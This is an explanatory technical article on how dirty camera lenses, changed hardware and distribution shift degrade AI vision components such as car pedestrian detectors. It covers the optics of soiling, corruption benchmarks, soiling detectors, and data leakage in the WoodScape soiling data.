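# How dirty lenses and changed hardware degrade AI vision and other learned components, and how to decide when to intervene

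## Why a small change in the image can defeat a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from example data instead of written rules. Examples include the pedestrian detector in a car and the software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Developers show the component many pictures with the right answers and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match. They then usually freeze those numbers and ship the product. After that, the component works on whatever images its camera or scanner produces.

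The images and hardware that a learned component depends on change over the years. Mud, dust, water, frost or a greasy film settles on the lens or the glass in front of it, which engineers call soiling. A hospital updates a scanner, a technician puts a robot's camera back at a slightly different angle, or a manufacturer moves the software to a cheaper chip. A person looking at the images may notice very little, but the component can start to miss things it used to find. It raises no error when this happens, because it returns an answer for any image. Its fitness, meaning how well it matches its task, its surroundings and the hardware that feeds it, has dropped. Somebody then has to notice the drop, work out what changed, and decide whether to clean the lens or recalibrate, retrain or switch off the component.

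### From the street to a detection

The imaging chain is everything between the scene and the model's input. When a camera behind a car's windscreen films a pedestrian at the kerb, light from the pedestrian passes through the windscreen and the lens to the sensor, which converts it into a grid of numbers. A processor in the camera fills in colours, corrects the white balance, suppresses noise and sets the brightness. A codec may compress the result, and software then shrinks it to the size the model accepts.

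The last steps of preparing an image for a model often use constants that come from the training data. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) subtracted a fixed average from each colour channel before passing images to their classifiers (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1). Those averages describe ImageNet, a research collection of labelled photographs, and they stay the same however dirty the lens is.

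The model turns the grid into a score. In symbols,

score = f(g(s))

where s is the scene, g the imaging chain and f the model. The system compares the score with its operating threshold, the value above which an output counts as a detection. With a threshold of 0.50, a pedestrian who scores 0.52 makes the car brake, and one who scores 0.48 has no effect on the car at all.

Developers fit f to pictures from the cameras they had. If the pictures in use differ from those, the component faces a distribution shift. Schneider and colleagues give the formal definition of the variety that matters most here, covariate shift. With x for the picture and y for the correct label,

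p_train(x) ≠ p_use(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_use(y | x).

The mix of pictures changes, and the right answer for a given picture does not. A pedestrian behind a smear is still a pedestrian.

The second half of that definition is an idealisation, and it fails in two ways. A thick enough layer of dirt hides the pedestrian, so that no observer could recover the label from the pixels. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, leaves out the harshest level of a standard set of corrupted images because the object is often no longer visible. In the milder failure, a clearly visible pedestrian behind a dirty lens can produce the same grey values as a faint shadow behind a clean one, so the probability that those pixels show a pedestrian changes. For light soiling the definition holds well enough, and this case is more puzzling because the component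 fails even though the information is still in the image.

### Dirt on a lens acts as a veil

A crumb of mud on a camera usually appears in the image as a soft patch, because the camera is focused on the street many metres away and the mud is right in front of the lens. Light from each point on the street fills the lens opening, or aperture, and the lens focuses it onto one spot on the sensor. The mud blocks part of that light, and neighbouring pixels lose nearly the same share, which blurs the crumb's outline.

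Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, worked out the optics. Dirt does two things at once. It absorbs part of the light from the scene, which darkens the patch, and it scatters light from elsewhere into the camera, which brightens it. Their equation is

I = I₀ · (α ∗ k) + I_α ∗ k

Here I₀ is the clean image, α the fraction of light that the dirt lets through, I_α the light that the dirt itself sends into the camera, and "∗ k" the smearing of both by the lack of focus. Writing a for the blocked share after smearing, and L for the brightness of the dirt, gives a simpler form:

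I′ = (1 − a) I + a L

The term aL is a simplification. Gu and colleagues model the scattered light as the total light falling on the lens, including light from outside the picture, multiplied by a function that depends on the kind of dirt. Like aL, the scattered light in their model is zero where the dirt blocks nothing. They tested the model by projecting shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens, which let them measure the weakened light and the scattered light separately. Together, the two parts predicted a fully lit picture with a mean error of 0.6%.

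What happens to contrast follows in one line. Subtract the values of two neighbouring pixels and the dirt's own brightness drops out:

I′₁ − I′₂ = (1 − a)(I₁ − I₂)

In an invented example, a pedestrian has a grey value of 80 against a background of 110, and the dirt blocks 30% of the aperture, so a = 0.3. A crude detector reports a pedestrian wherever the grey values differ by at least 25.

| Lens | Pedestrian | Background | Difference | Difference as share of background |
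|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 110 | 30 | 27% |
| Dark dirt in shade (L = 20) | 62 | 83 | 21 | 25% |
| Sunlit dirt (L = 150) | 101 | 122 | 21 | 17% |

The difference falls from 30 to 21 in both dirty cases, and the detector reports nothing. Detection would already fail at a blocked share of one sixth, whereas a pedestrian in a black coat who differs from the background by 60 would stay above the threshold until the share reached 58%. Dirt therefore removes marginal detections first, so an average over easy and hard scenes can look good even when the detector fails in the hard ones. The last column shows why the same dirt may be harmless in the morning but cause trouble when the sun hits the glass.

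Real networks are more complex than a comparison of two grey values with a fixed number, but their first layers typically contain filters that respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. An even veil shrinks the output of such a filter by the same factor of 1 − a.

The veil multiplies the picture point by point, so fine detail survives in weakened form wherever some light gets through, and software can remove the veil afterwards. Gu and colleagues did so by measuring the dirt pattern, and Li and Cao (2025), in *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, train a network to restore pictures taken through muddy water, dirt and other particles. But the sensor adds its noise after the light has passed the dirt, so stretching the contrast back by 1/0.7 also makes that noise 1.4 times larger, and compression may already have rounded away the faintest differences.

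Other faults at the front of a camera fit the simple formula less well. Scratches on a plastic lens protector produce many different patterns and occasional flare (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2023). Even a clean camera adds a weak veil of haze to the picture. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) traces this to light bouncing around inside the lens, body and sensor. One bright object lowers the contrast of the whole picture this way, so the effect of a low sun can be mistaken for a dirty lens.

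### How much accuracy networks lost

The best-known measurements of such losses go back to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced ImageNet-C. The benchmark digitally corrupts the ImageNet test photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog, frost, low contrast and compression, each at five levels of severity. All the corruptions are simulated, so the benchmark does not directly measure the effect of real dirt on a lens.

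For each corruption c, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network that serves as the yardstick:

CE_c = (Σₛ E_{s,c}) / (Σₛ E_{s,c} of AlexNet)

The mean corruption error averages a network's errors over the 15 corruptions, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7. On clean photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted images. The score understates the drop in accuracy. ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean test photographs correctly, but Schneider and colleagues measured an average of 39.2% on the corrupted ones.

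Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this with human vision, which copes with snow, blur and pixelation, even in combinations a person has never seen. A person looking at the pedestrian in the example above would hardly notice the loss of nine grey levels.

### Why a network can lose more than a person

Reliance on texture is part of the reason. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of compressed models that process pictures and text together, cites work by Geirhos and colleagues in which networks depended heavily on surface texture and therefore suffered badly from blur, which removes fine detail. A veil does less harm than blur in this respect, because it weakens detail without erasing it. But the grain of a coat or a road surface already has little contrast, so when a veil reduces all contrast by 30%, the texture gets close to the noise level long before the outline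 of the body does.

A second cause is that many vision networks use batch normalisation, which relies on statistics stored during training. A layer produces feature maps, each recording how strongly a particular pattern is present at each place in the image. Training stores a mean μ and a variance σ² for each map. In use, the network subtracts the stored mean and divides by the stored standard deviation. This is meant to give the next layer values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which the later layers depend on.

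Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a map of edge strength had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. A veil with a = 0.3 over the whole picture reduces these to 7 and 2.8. The network still subtracts 10 and divides by 4, so the next layer receives values with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.7, instead of the 0 and 1 it received in training.

Schneider and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from this source by recomputing the network's means and variances on unlabeled corrupted pictures, leaving its learned weights unchanged. The mean corruption error of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. The error fell to 71.4 with just one picture when they blended its statistics with the stored ones, and the gain was nearly complete with 16 to 32 pictures. Across 25 network designs, the error typically fell by about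 ten points. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently proposed the same remedy.

The result applies only partly to a dirty lens. The same dirt stays in place over thousands of pictures, which suits the method, and Schneider and colleagues give dirt on a camera as an example. But batch normalisation pools its statistics over the whole picture, so a smear in one corner is mixed with the clean remainder, and a single corrected mean suits neither. New statistics also didn't help networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One stayed at about 52, and a larger one got slightly worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Stale statistics are therefore a good explanation for older or smaller networks of this type, but not for models with very broad training.

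Shortcuts tied to one camera are harder to spot. A camera and its processor leave traces in every picture, such as a typical sharpening or compression pattern. If most training pictures of one class came from one device, those traces predict the label, and the model can learn to rely on them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites experiments by Ramos and colleagues, who found traces of acquisition and processing throughout the features of vision models, in some cases strong enough to override what the picture showed. A new camera removes the trace and the accuracy that depended on it, even if the new pictures look better to people.

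These errors are more troublesome because the model's confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. A classifier usually converts its raw class scores into percentages with the softmax formula, which depends only on the differences between the scores. If haze over the image lowers every raw score by the same amount, the percentages stay the same. If it lowers the right class's score more than a wrong one's, the wrong class can come out at 95%. A stated confidence of 90% reliably means nine correct answers in ten only for images like those used to check it. The problem is worse for detectors, because a missed pedestrian and an empty pavement both produce low scores and can't be told apart from the output alone.

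### Where results on ImageNet-C stand now

The contrast between fragile networks and sturdy people needs an update. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures what it was meant to, which is how well models handle unfamiliar images. Recent models train on huge collections of web images that already include blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. On a simplified 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the average accuracy of the models they tested stays near or above 60%, and the scores are close together. A good score may mean that a model can handle unfamiliar images, or only that it trained on similar ones.

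They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely appear on the web, such as pictures rebuilt from tiles of other pictures, and compared models with 19 people in a darkened laboratory over 11,400 trials. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so distortion does not always reduce a network's accuracy more than a person's. The experiment does not show how a driver compares with a driving system, because people had 2.5 seconds per picture and 16 categories to choose from, and no one tested a muddy lens.

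Models now vary widely in robustness. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a vision model with 7 billion parameters, reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6 (lower is better), against 24.1 for its predecessor and 30.0 for SigLIP 2, another leading model. At the other end, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. That version reached 55.0% on changed brightness but 17.6% on changed contrast. The gap is relevant here because lowering the contrast of a whole picture amounts to applying the veil formula with the same a everywhere and L set to the average grey.

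A camera in a car or robot often feeds a small model, because computing power and electricity are scarce there. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers, a newer type of network, with a technique that saves computation by merging parts of the picture. They averaged between 41% and 51% at the highest severity on two harder successors to ImageNet-C. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the corruption error formula to models that answer questions about pictures, but its baseline is a recent model instead of AlexNet, so its percentages are not comparable with ResNet-50's 76.7.

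Adding dirty pictures to the training data works for the kind of dirt they show but carries over badly to other kinds. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training on particular corruptions did not help with others. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* cites findings that training on random noise made networks better at handling noise but worse at handling fog and low contrast, the two corruptions closest to a veil.

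### Scene, sensor or computation

Fog and a greasy lens can produce nearly the same picture, because both reduce contrast and add stray light. The remedy for fog is to slow down or wait, and the remedy for grease is to wipe the lens, so anyone who has to act needs to know the origin of the fault as well as its appearance. A change can enter the expression f(g(s)) in three places. Fog alters the scene s. Dirt, scratches or a replacement camera alter the imaging chain g. A different chip alters f, because it may round intermediate results differently and so produce a different score from exactly the same pixel values. In that last case the input distribution has not shifted, so inspecting the pictures will not reveal the fault.

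*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, offers the most systematic classification of image faults so far. It labels each fault by where it arises (the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, or the transfer of data through the system) and by what it looks like (for example noise, blur, occlusion or a colour change). The combinations yield twelve groups. "Causal" here refers only to the place of origin, and the scheme cannot identify a fault's cause from the finished image.

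An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and an overly strong noise filter all soften the image, but in different ways. Focus blur varies with distance, motion blur has a direction, and the filter tends to soften the whole frame evenly. A detector that works with one kind of blur may therefore fail on another.

Becker and colleagues also found that the same severity level can represent very different amounts of change in different test sets. They measured how much each simulated fault changes a picture using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the picture is closer to the original. Level 1 of "Gaussian blur" gives 27.5 decibels in the ImageNet-C version. In a version from research on picture quality, it gives 50, the top of their scale, which means no measurable change. For simulated lens obstruction, the fault most like soiling, the five levels give 15.9, 15.4, 15.2, 15.2 and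 15.4, so level 5 is slightly milder than level 3 by this measure. A claim that a detector "withstands level 3 dirt" is therefore of very little use without such a measurement.

Sources classify lens dirt differently. The taxonomy's overview of its twelve groups puts dirt and droplets on the lens under the environment, because that is where they come from. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, the documentation for a toolkit that simulates such faults, puts them under the sensor, and puts fog under the path between sensor and target. The toolkit's classification is better for deciding what to do, because the dirt moves with the camera and can be wiped off. The taxonomy does not cover the chip that runs the model. Its last stage covers faults that occur on the image's way to the model, such as broken cables and memory errors.

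The same distinction applies to the operational design domain, the term in automated driving for the roads, weather, light and speeds in which a system is designed to work. Dense fog can take a car outside its domain, and the system must then hand over control or stop. If a film of dried mud covers the lens on a bright, dry afternoon, the detector can miss a pedestrian even though the road, weather, light and speed are all within the domain. Unless the domain also includes the state of the lens, it does not require the system to hand over or stop.

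## Mud and water on the cameras of cars

In fine weather, dried mud on the lens is a common problem for parking cameras. Many cars have four of them, at the front, rear and both sides, and software combines their views into one picture of the car's surroundings. Each has a fisheye lens with a field of view of more than 180 degrees. *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes such cameras as widespread in mass-produced vehicles. They cover roughly the first ten metres around the car, which matters for parking and creeping through traffic jams.

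Wipers clear the view of a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen, but they don't reach surround-view cameras, which sit on the outside of the body. Lenses usually get dirty when tyres throw up mud and water or the wind deposits dust, according to *Let's Get Dirty*, a 2021 paper by Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, largely from the car-parts supplier Valeo. Frost and cleaning foam can also cover a lens. Neighbouring views overlap, so another camera can sometimes see what the dirt hides, but only near the edge of its own picture, where a fisheye lens distorts shapes most.

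### Opaque, semi-transparent and transparent soiling

*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) divides soiling into two classes. A region is opaque if nobody could tell what lies behind it, and transparent if it looks blurred or deformed but the colours of the scene still show through. The class depends on what remains visible, not on the substance, so a thick drop of water can count as opaque.

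*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) used an additional semi-transparent class, but annotators often disagreed about where it began. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) therefore rewrote the class definitions. The last column below gives each class's share of the pixels in WoodScape's public soiling images. WoodScape is Valeo's collection of fisheye images.

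| Class | What remains visible | Examples | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Everything | Clean lens | 39% |
| Transparent | Lines and structures stay intact, colours shift in tone | A little dust | 12% |
| Semi-transparent | Lines bend or colours become unrecognisable, but objects remain distinguishable | More dust, water drops | 19% |
| Opaque | Nothing | Mud, leaves, strongly distorting drops | 30% |

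Mud tends to dry quickly and then stays on the same pixels for the rest of the drive, whereas water and foam move. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues point out that even moving drops change more slowly than falling rain or snow, which is one way a dirty lens differs from bad weather.

The WoodScape dataset made research on the subject possible outside Valeo. *WoodScape Motion Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes its labels, which cover the outlines, distance and motion of objects, as well as dirt on the lens. Valeo's team put random patterns of soiling on the lenses, sent drivers out for a while, then repeated this. The pictures showed real dirt on real roads, but the team had no clean versions of them, so it couldn't measure how much the dirt reduced accuracy.

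### Losses in segmentation

Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues used software to add mud to clean pictures, which gave them matched pairs of clean and muddy pictures. They then tested DeepLabV3+, an established network for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Segmentation is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the area where the network's output and the correct labels overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The mean over the classes is the mIoU, and a perfect score is 100%.

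The researchers used 10,000 pairs of clean and soiled pictures, 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained one copy of the network on clean pictures and another on soiled ones, then repeated the experiment on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken with ordinary lenses.

| Pictures | Trained on | mIoU on clean pictures | mIoU on soiled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoodScape | Clean | 56.6% | 34.8% |
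| WoodScape | Soiled | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| Cityscapes | Clean | 38.1% | 26.6% |
| Cityscapes | Soiled | 35.5% | 38.0% |

The network trained only on clean WoodScape pictures lost 21.8 points, or 39% of its score. Training on artificial mud recovered more than half of that loss but lowered the score on clean pictures by 4.5 points, which matters because most driving happens with clean lenses.

The figures don't separate the pixels under the mud from those beside it. Some loss is unavoidable because a network can only guess what lies behind an opaque patch, but the table doesn't show how much of the rest of the picture the network also got wrong. The figures also average over all amounts of mud, although the effect depends on the task and the kind of soiling. In a real picture from the same paper, a large water drop ruined the segmentation of the road, but the system still detected a bus behind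 the drop.

### Object detectors in simulated mud

*Performance Degradation of Object Detection Neural Networks Under Natural Visual Contamination*, a study from Széchenyi István University in Hungary published in the journal *Computers* in April 2026, systematically varied the amount of mud. The street, the cars and the mud all came from aiSim, a driving simulator. The study used 7,288 clean pictures from six scenes: a car park, a roundabout, a city-centre street, a main road in heavy snow, and a residential street in dry weather and in rain. It made ten muddy versions of each picture, about 72,880 in total. The two residential scenes account for 60% of the material.

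The simulator's method for generating mud is undisclosed, so the researchers measured how much the mud changed the picture. They converted the clean and muddy pictures to greyscale and defined dirtiness as the share of pixels that differed by more than a fixed amount τ. A thin film that changes every pixel by slightly less than τ therefore counts as 0% dirty, even though it can lower the contrast of the whole picture.

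They tested six families of detectors, most of them from YOLO, a widely used line of fast detectors, and each in several sizes: YOLOv8, YOLO-World, YOLO-NAS, YOLOv11, YOLOv12 and RT-DETR. All had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and none received further training. The detectors had to find pedestrians and vehicles. Four measures entered the score: recall (the share of real objects found), F1 (which combines recall with precision, the share of reported objects that are real) and two versions of mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all operating thresholds. The robustness index averages the relative losses:

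RI = 1 − (1/4) Σₘ (m_clean − m_dirty) / m_clean

If the four measures fell by 10%, 20%, 20% and 30%, the index would be 0.80.

Every model family lost accuracy. The smallest models looked competitive on clean pictures but lost the most, which is awkward for carmakers, who often have to use small models. Medium-sized models came close to the largest ones. YOLOv11 had the highest index at nearly all levels of mud. The study presents its losses as curves and ranks the models in words, so it is more useful for comparing models than for finding the percentage that any one of them lost.

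The curves don't fall evenly: several families dipped at about 12% dirtiness, then recovered at higher levels. To explain this, the researchers computed how concentrated the mud was near the centre of the picture, giving central pixels more weight, and found a peak at the same 12%. They conclude that central mud does more damage. That is plausible for a forward view, where distant cars and pedestrians appear near the middle, but the evidence is thin because the simulator placed the mud at random and the conclusion rests on one dip coinciding with one peak. A stronger test would keep the amount of mud constant and vary its position.

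An earlier study from the same university, *Investigating the Impact of Environmental Factors on Autonomous Vehicle Sensors* (2025), used software to add five levels of mud to 558 real pictures from a drive around the campus at 20 to 25 km/h. YOLOv10 had the most consistent precision and F1. The 2026 study didn't include YOLOv10, so the two together don't identify a best detector for muddy lenses. Their mud levels also aren't equivalent. In the earlier study, the level depended on the probability that the software applied mud, so a higher level may have produced more muddy pictures rather than muddier ones.

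Mud lands on a lens by chance, but someone trying to mislead a system can choose the position and appearance of a mark so that a small sticker or a barely noticeable pattern makes the model overlook an object or report one that isn't there. Tests with random dirt estimate how well a system copes with ordinary driving, not how much harm a deliberate mark could do. A soiling detector offers little protection against such marks, because they may be too small to trigger it. The terminology can be confusing, because the 2025 campus study calls its random mud "adversarial", a word that usually refers to deliberate deception.

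### How a soiling detector works

A car's computer already runs a network that finds objects and segments the scene. Its encoder turns the picture into feature maps, and separate decoders turn these maps into answers for each task. *SoilingNet* adds a decoder for soiling. The decoders share the encoder, so most of the computation happens only once. This mattered because the target was a low-power chip that performs about a trillion operations per second.

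The new decoder can detect soiling at three levels of detail. At the coarsest level, it detects whether opaque or transparent soiling is present anywhere in the picture. It can also divide the picture into tiles, for instance of 64 by 64 pixels, and classify each one. With single-pixel tiles, the task becomes segmentation and produces an exact outline of the dirt. The whole-picture result is enough to start a washer, but only the finer results show which part of the view is still usable.

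People draw rough polygons around the dirt, and software converts them into labels for the chosen level. Training then adjusts the network's decoder until its outputs match the labels. *SoilingNet* found between 98.9% and 99.9% of the soiled tiles, depending on the camera. Its precision was much lower, ranging from 59% on the front camera, where about four in ten alarms were false, to 71% on the right camera.

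Das and colleagues changed the decoder to estimate what share of each tile is clean and what share has transparent, semi-transparent or opaque soiling, with a typical error of about ten percentage points per class. A carmaker can then set the washer to start at a chosen amount of dirt. Earlier versions gave each tile the class with the highest score and started the washer if most tiles were not clean. In their example, a tile that scored 47% for clean, 5% for transparent, 13% for semi-transparent and 35% for opaque was labelled clean, although the three soiled classes totalled 53%. The new decoder also ran about ten times faster than one for segmentation.

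Das and colleagues divided each picture into a grid of 4 by 4 tiles and found that clouds and sun glare were often mistaken for opaque dirt. *SoilingNet* tended to label motion blur as transparent soiling. The newer system correctly classified only 24% of transparent tiles on the left camera and labelled 37% of them opaque, but it classified 79% correctly on the right camera. People also find the intermediate classes hardest to judge, so some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels.

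*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a simpler alarm for surveillance cameras that doesn't need a large network. It responds to a collapse of texture or a sudden change of brightness. It gave no false alarms in 9.09 hours of recordings. But it detected 67% of the faults it was designed for and less than 2% of the others in one test collection, so it would be a poor substitute for a detector that has to recognise dust, drops and mud.

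### Training a detector on generated dirt

Real pictures taken through dirty lenses are expensive to collect and label, so *SoilingNet* and *Let's Get Dirty* generate artificial ones with generative adversarial networks. One network produces pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve until the generated pictures look realistic. The version used here, CycleGAN, learns to turn clean pictures into soiled ones from a set of each, and the two sets don't have to show the same scenes.

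CycleGAN alone changes the entire picture, including the parts that should stay clean. The basic method in *Let's Get Dirty* gets around this in four steps:

1. CycleGAN produces a soiled version I_s of a clean picture I at a quarter of the original width and height.
2. A segmentation network, trained on real soiling, finds the dirt in I_s and produces a mask m, which is 1 on dirt and 0 elsewhere.
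3. A blur softens the edges of the mask to imitate real dirt.
4. Another network enlarges I_s and m to full size, and the software combines them with the clean picture:

Î = (1 − m) I + m I_s

This has the same form as the veil formula for a dirty lens, with generated dirt in place of the dirt's own brightness. The mask also serves as a label, so new pictures need no manual labeling. The method handles mud better than water because a water drop bends light from other parts of the scene. A second method, DirtyGAN, learns typical shapes of dirt and blends between them to create new ones.

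The authors then trained a detector to outline soiling and tested it on 2,000 real pictures.

| Training pictures | Score on real soiling |
|---|---|
| 8,000 generated | 47.41% |
| 8,000 real | 73.95% |
| 8,000 real, plus ordinary variations such as flips and contrast changes (16,000 in all) | 78.20% |
| 8,000 real and 8,000 generated | 91.71% |

The paper's summary rounds the gain of 17.76 percentage points to 18%. Ordinary variations gained only about four points, so having more pictures doesn't explain the improvement. Generated dirt added variety to the real examples but could not replace them, because on its own it did far worse than real dirt. In *SoilingNet*, a simpler use of generated pictures had raised the detection rate only from 55% to 58%.

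### From an alarm to a washer or the driver

An alarm can lead to three kinds of intervention. The first choice is to clean the lens. Valeo's system sprays warm water, which also clears ice, and some systems then blow off leftover drops with air. Others clean with ultrasonic hardware. While the dirt remains, the car can keep using the clean parts of the picture and give less weight to detections from the soiled parts. If too little of the view is left, it has to turn off the function that relies on the camera. Ganesh Sistu of Valeo told the conference newspaper CVPR Daily that soiling during a drive is a reason to turn off automated driving and return control to the driver.

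How a car can respond to a dirty lens depends on its level of automation. If a driver supervises everything, a warning may be enough. A car that drives itself needs a way to clean its own lenses or to continue safely without the affected camera. *SoilingNet* points out that older vision methods work on small regions, so a system can disable them just where the dirt is. This is riskier with a modern network, which combines information from the whole picture, because dirt in one corner can affect its output elsewhere.

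False alarms waste washer fluid, which matters because the tank is small and someone must refill it. The detector built by Das and colleagues labelled 9% of the clean tiles as soiled and fewer than 1% of the soiled tiles as clean. A third of all tiles in the test were soiled, so about 85% of its alarms were right. If only one tile in a hundred were soiled in normal driving, the same error rates would mean that only about one alarm in ten was right, and a washer that reacted to single tiles would soon empty its tank.

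Waiting until most tiles look dirty avoids this, but it can miss a compact patch. In a grid of 16 tiles, mud could completely cover the four central ones without triggering an alarm, even though it would block the car's view of the area that may matter most.

### Leaked pictures and doubtful labels

The published accuracy figures for these detectors are less certain than they appear. Valeo released 5,000 of the 76,448 pictures used in *SoilingNet*, 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Beránek and colleagues found that the pictures came in runs of seven or eight successive frames from the same camera and scene, and that frames from the same run appeared in both the training and test sets.

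This is data leakage, since the test set contains material that the network has practically seen in training. It is especially harmful here because dried mud stays on the same pixels. If six frames of a run are in the training set and two in the test set, the network can get a good score by memorising that particular crust of mud. The score then doesn't show whether the network would recognise new mud on another car.

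Beránek and colleagues made a new split of 4,503 training and 497 test pictures that keeps all pictures from a run in the same set. This may not remove the problem entirely, because Valeo's drivers kept the same dirt on the lens for a while, so one coat of mud could appear in several runs.

The labels also had faults. They were plainly wrong in 685 pictures, for example because the labelled area was cut off. The boundary between transparent and semi-transparent was unclear in 519, and in about 1,375 the same scene had different classes in different frames. If these groups don't overlap, they make up just over half of the public collection.

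Removing the wrong and unclear labels from the training set left the networks' scores about the same and made training faster. Removing the inconsistent labels too made most networks worse, probably because few pictures remained. But Beránek and colleagues didn't clean the test labels, so a network that learned the better definitions could lose points wherever those labels were wrong. The experiment therefore can't show the full value of clean labels.

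On the new split, the nine segmentation networks of Beránek and colleagues labelled 91.2% to 94.0% of pixels correctly. They compare this with 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*, but caution that the results are not directly comparable. Valeo had used its much larger internal collection. The figures also appear to measure different things. The 87.4% matches the share of correct tiles in the 4-by-4 grid of Das and colleagues, where each tile covers a sixteenth of the picture, but Beránek and colleagues describe the tiles as 4 by 4 pixels. A sixteenth of a picture often contains several classes, so assigning it a single class is a different task from labelling pixels.

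Earlier accuracies on the public split are therefore unreliable estimates of performance on new dirt. They are probably too high, by an amount that nobody has measured. Valeo's internal tests may have the same fault, although the discovery doesn't prove it. *SoilingNet* took every tenth frame from short videos, and *TiledSoilingNet* took every fifteenth, or two pictures a second at 30 frames per second. Both papers describe splits that preserve the mix of soiling classes, but neither mentions keeping the frames of a video together. Das and colleagues noticed that random changes to the training pictures lowered their validation scores. They suspected that the unchanged pictures were easier to memorize, and memorization would raise validation scores if the split leaked.

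The gain from generated dirt deserves the same caution, because the generator learned from real WoodScape soiling. If the 2,000 test pictures came from the same drives, some generated patches may have closely matched dirt in the test, and the improvement could be smaller on a lens that neither network had seen.

### How well artificial dirt predicts real dirt

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, created the largest set of artificially soiled driving pictures described here. They started from nuScenes, a collection of recordings from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. To add dirt, their software divides each picture into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and places patches at random in the cells, making them stronger where the picture is bright. It combines three layers of patches M₀, M₁ and M₂, each randomly turned,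 scaled and shifted, and adds them to the pixel values:

I′ = min(max(I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0), 255)

The opacity α is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for light, moderate and heavy dirt, and the density of the patches also changes. The outer part of the formula keeps the result between black (0) and white (255).

Unlike the veil formula, this one changes the pixel values without first weakening the light from the scene. If a patch adds 60 grey levels to a pedestrian at 80 and a background at 110, they become 140 and 170, and the difference is still 30. If it adds 200, both reach the maximum of 255 and the pedestrian disappears. Away from its edges, an even patch tends to either preserve contrast or erase it, whereas a real film of dirt would weaken it gradually.

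Kumar and colleagues measured how much the pictures changed with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. The three levels of dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88. The three levels of simulated water, which blurs the picture and overlays drops, lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. Hazy patches based on WoodScape's soiling masks lowered it by only 0.074.

They also tested three models that combine several sensor views into an overhead map. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) had noted that earlier soiling research neglected such models. SimpleBEV lost 27.6% of its score for finding vehicles, BEVCar 15.2% for mapping the surroundings and BEVFusion 14.1% for detecting objects in three dimensions. The tasks and scores differ, so these losses don't show which model is most robust. BEVFusion also uses lidar,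 a backup that camera-only cars lack. It held up reasonably well when only the cameras were degraded, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025).

These checks show that the artificial dirt disturbs the models, but not that real dirt would cause the same loss. Kumar and colleagues call the artificial dirt an approximation. The best evidence on the gap comes from *Let's Get Dirty*, where a detector trained only on generated soiling reached 47% on real soiling, against 74% for one trained on real pictures. Non-experts in the same project couldn't tell the generated pictures from real ones, so dirt that looks right to people can still lack features that matter to a network.

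Newer datasets still use artificial faults because they allow exact control. For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 kinds of camera degradation at five severities to ten real driving clips. This produced 600 degraded clips, each with a sensor health score. Such datasets are useful for comparing models under equal conditions, for example to find out whether a small model fails before a larger one. They are a weak basis for predicting how many pedestrians a particular car will miss on a muddy road.

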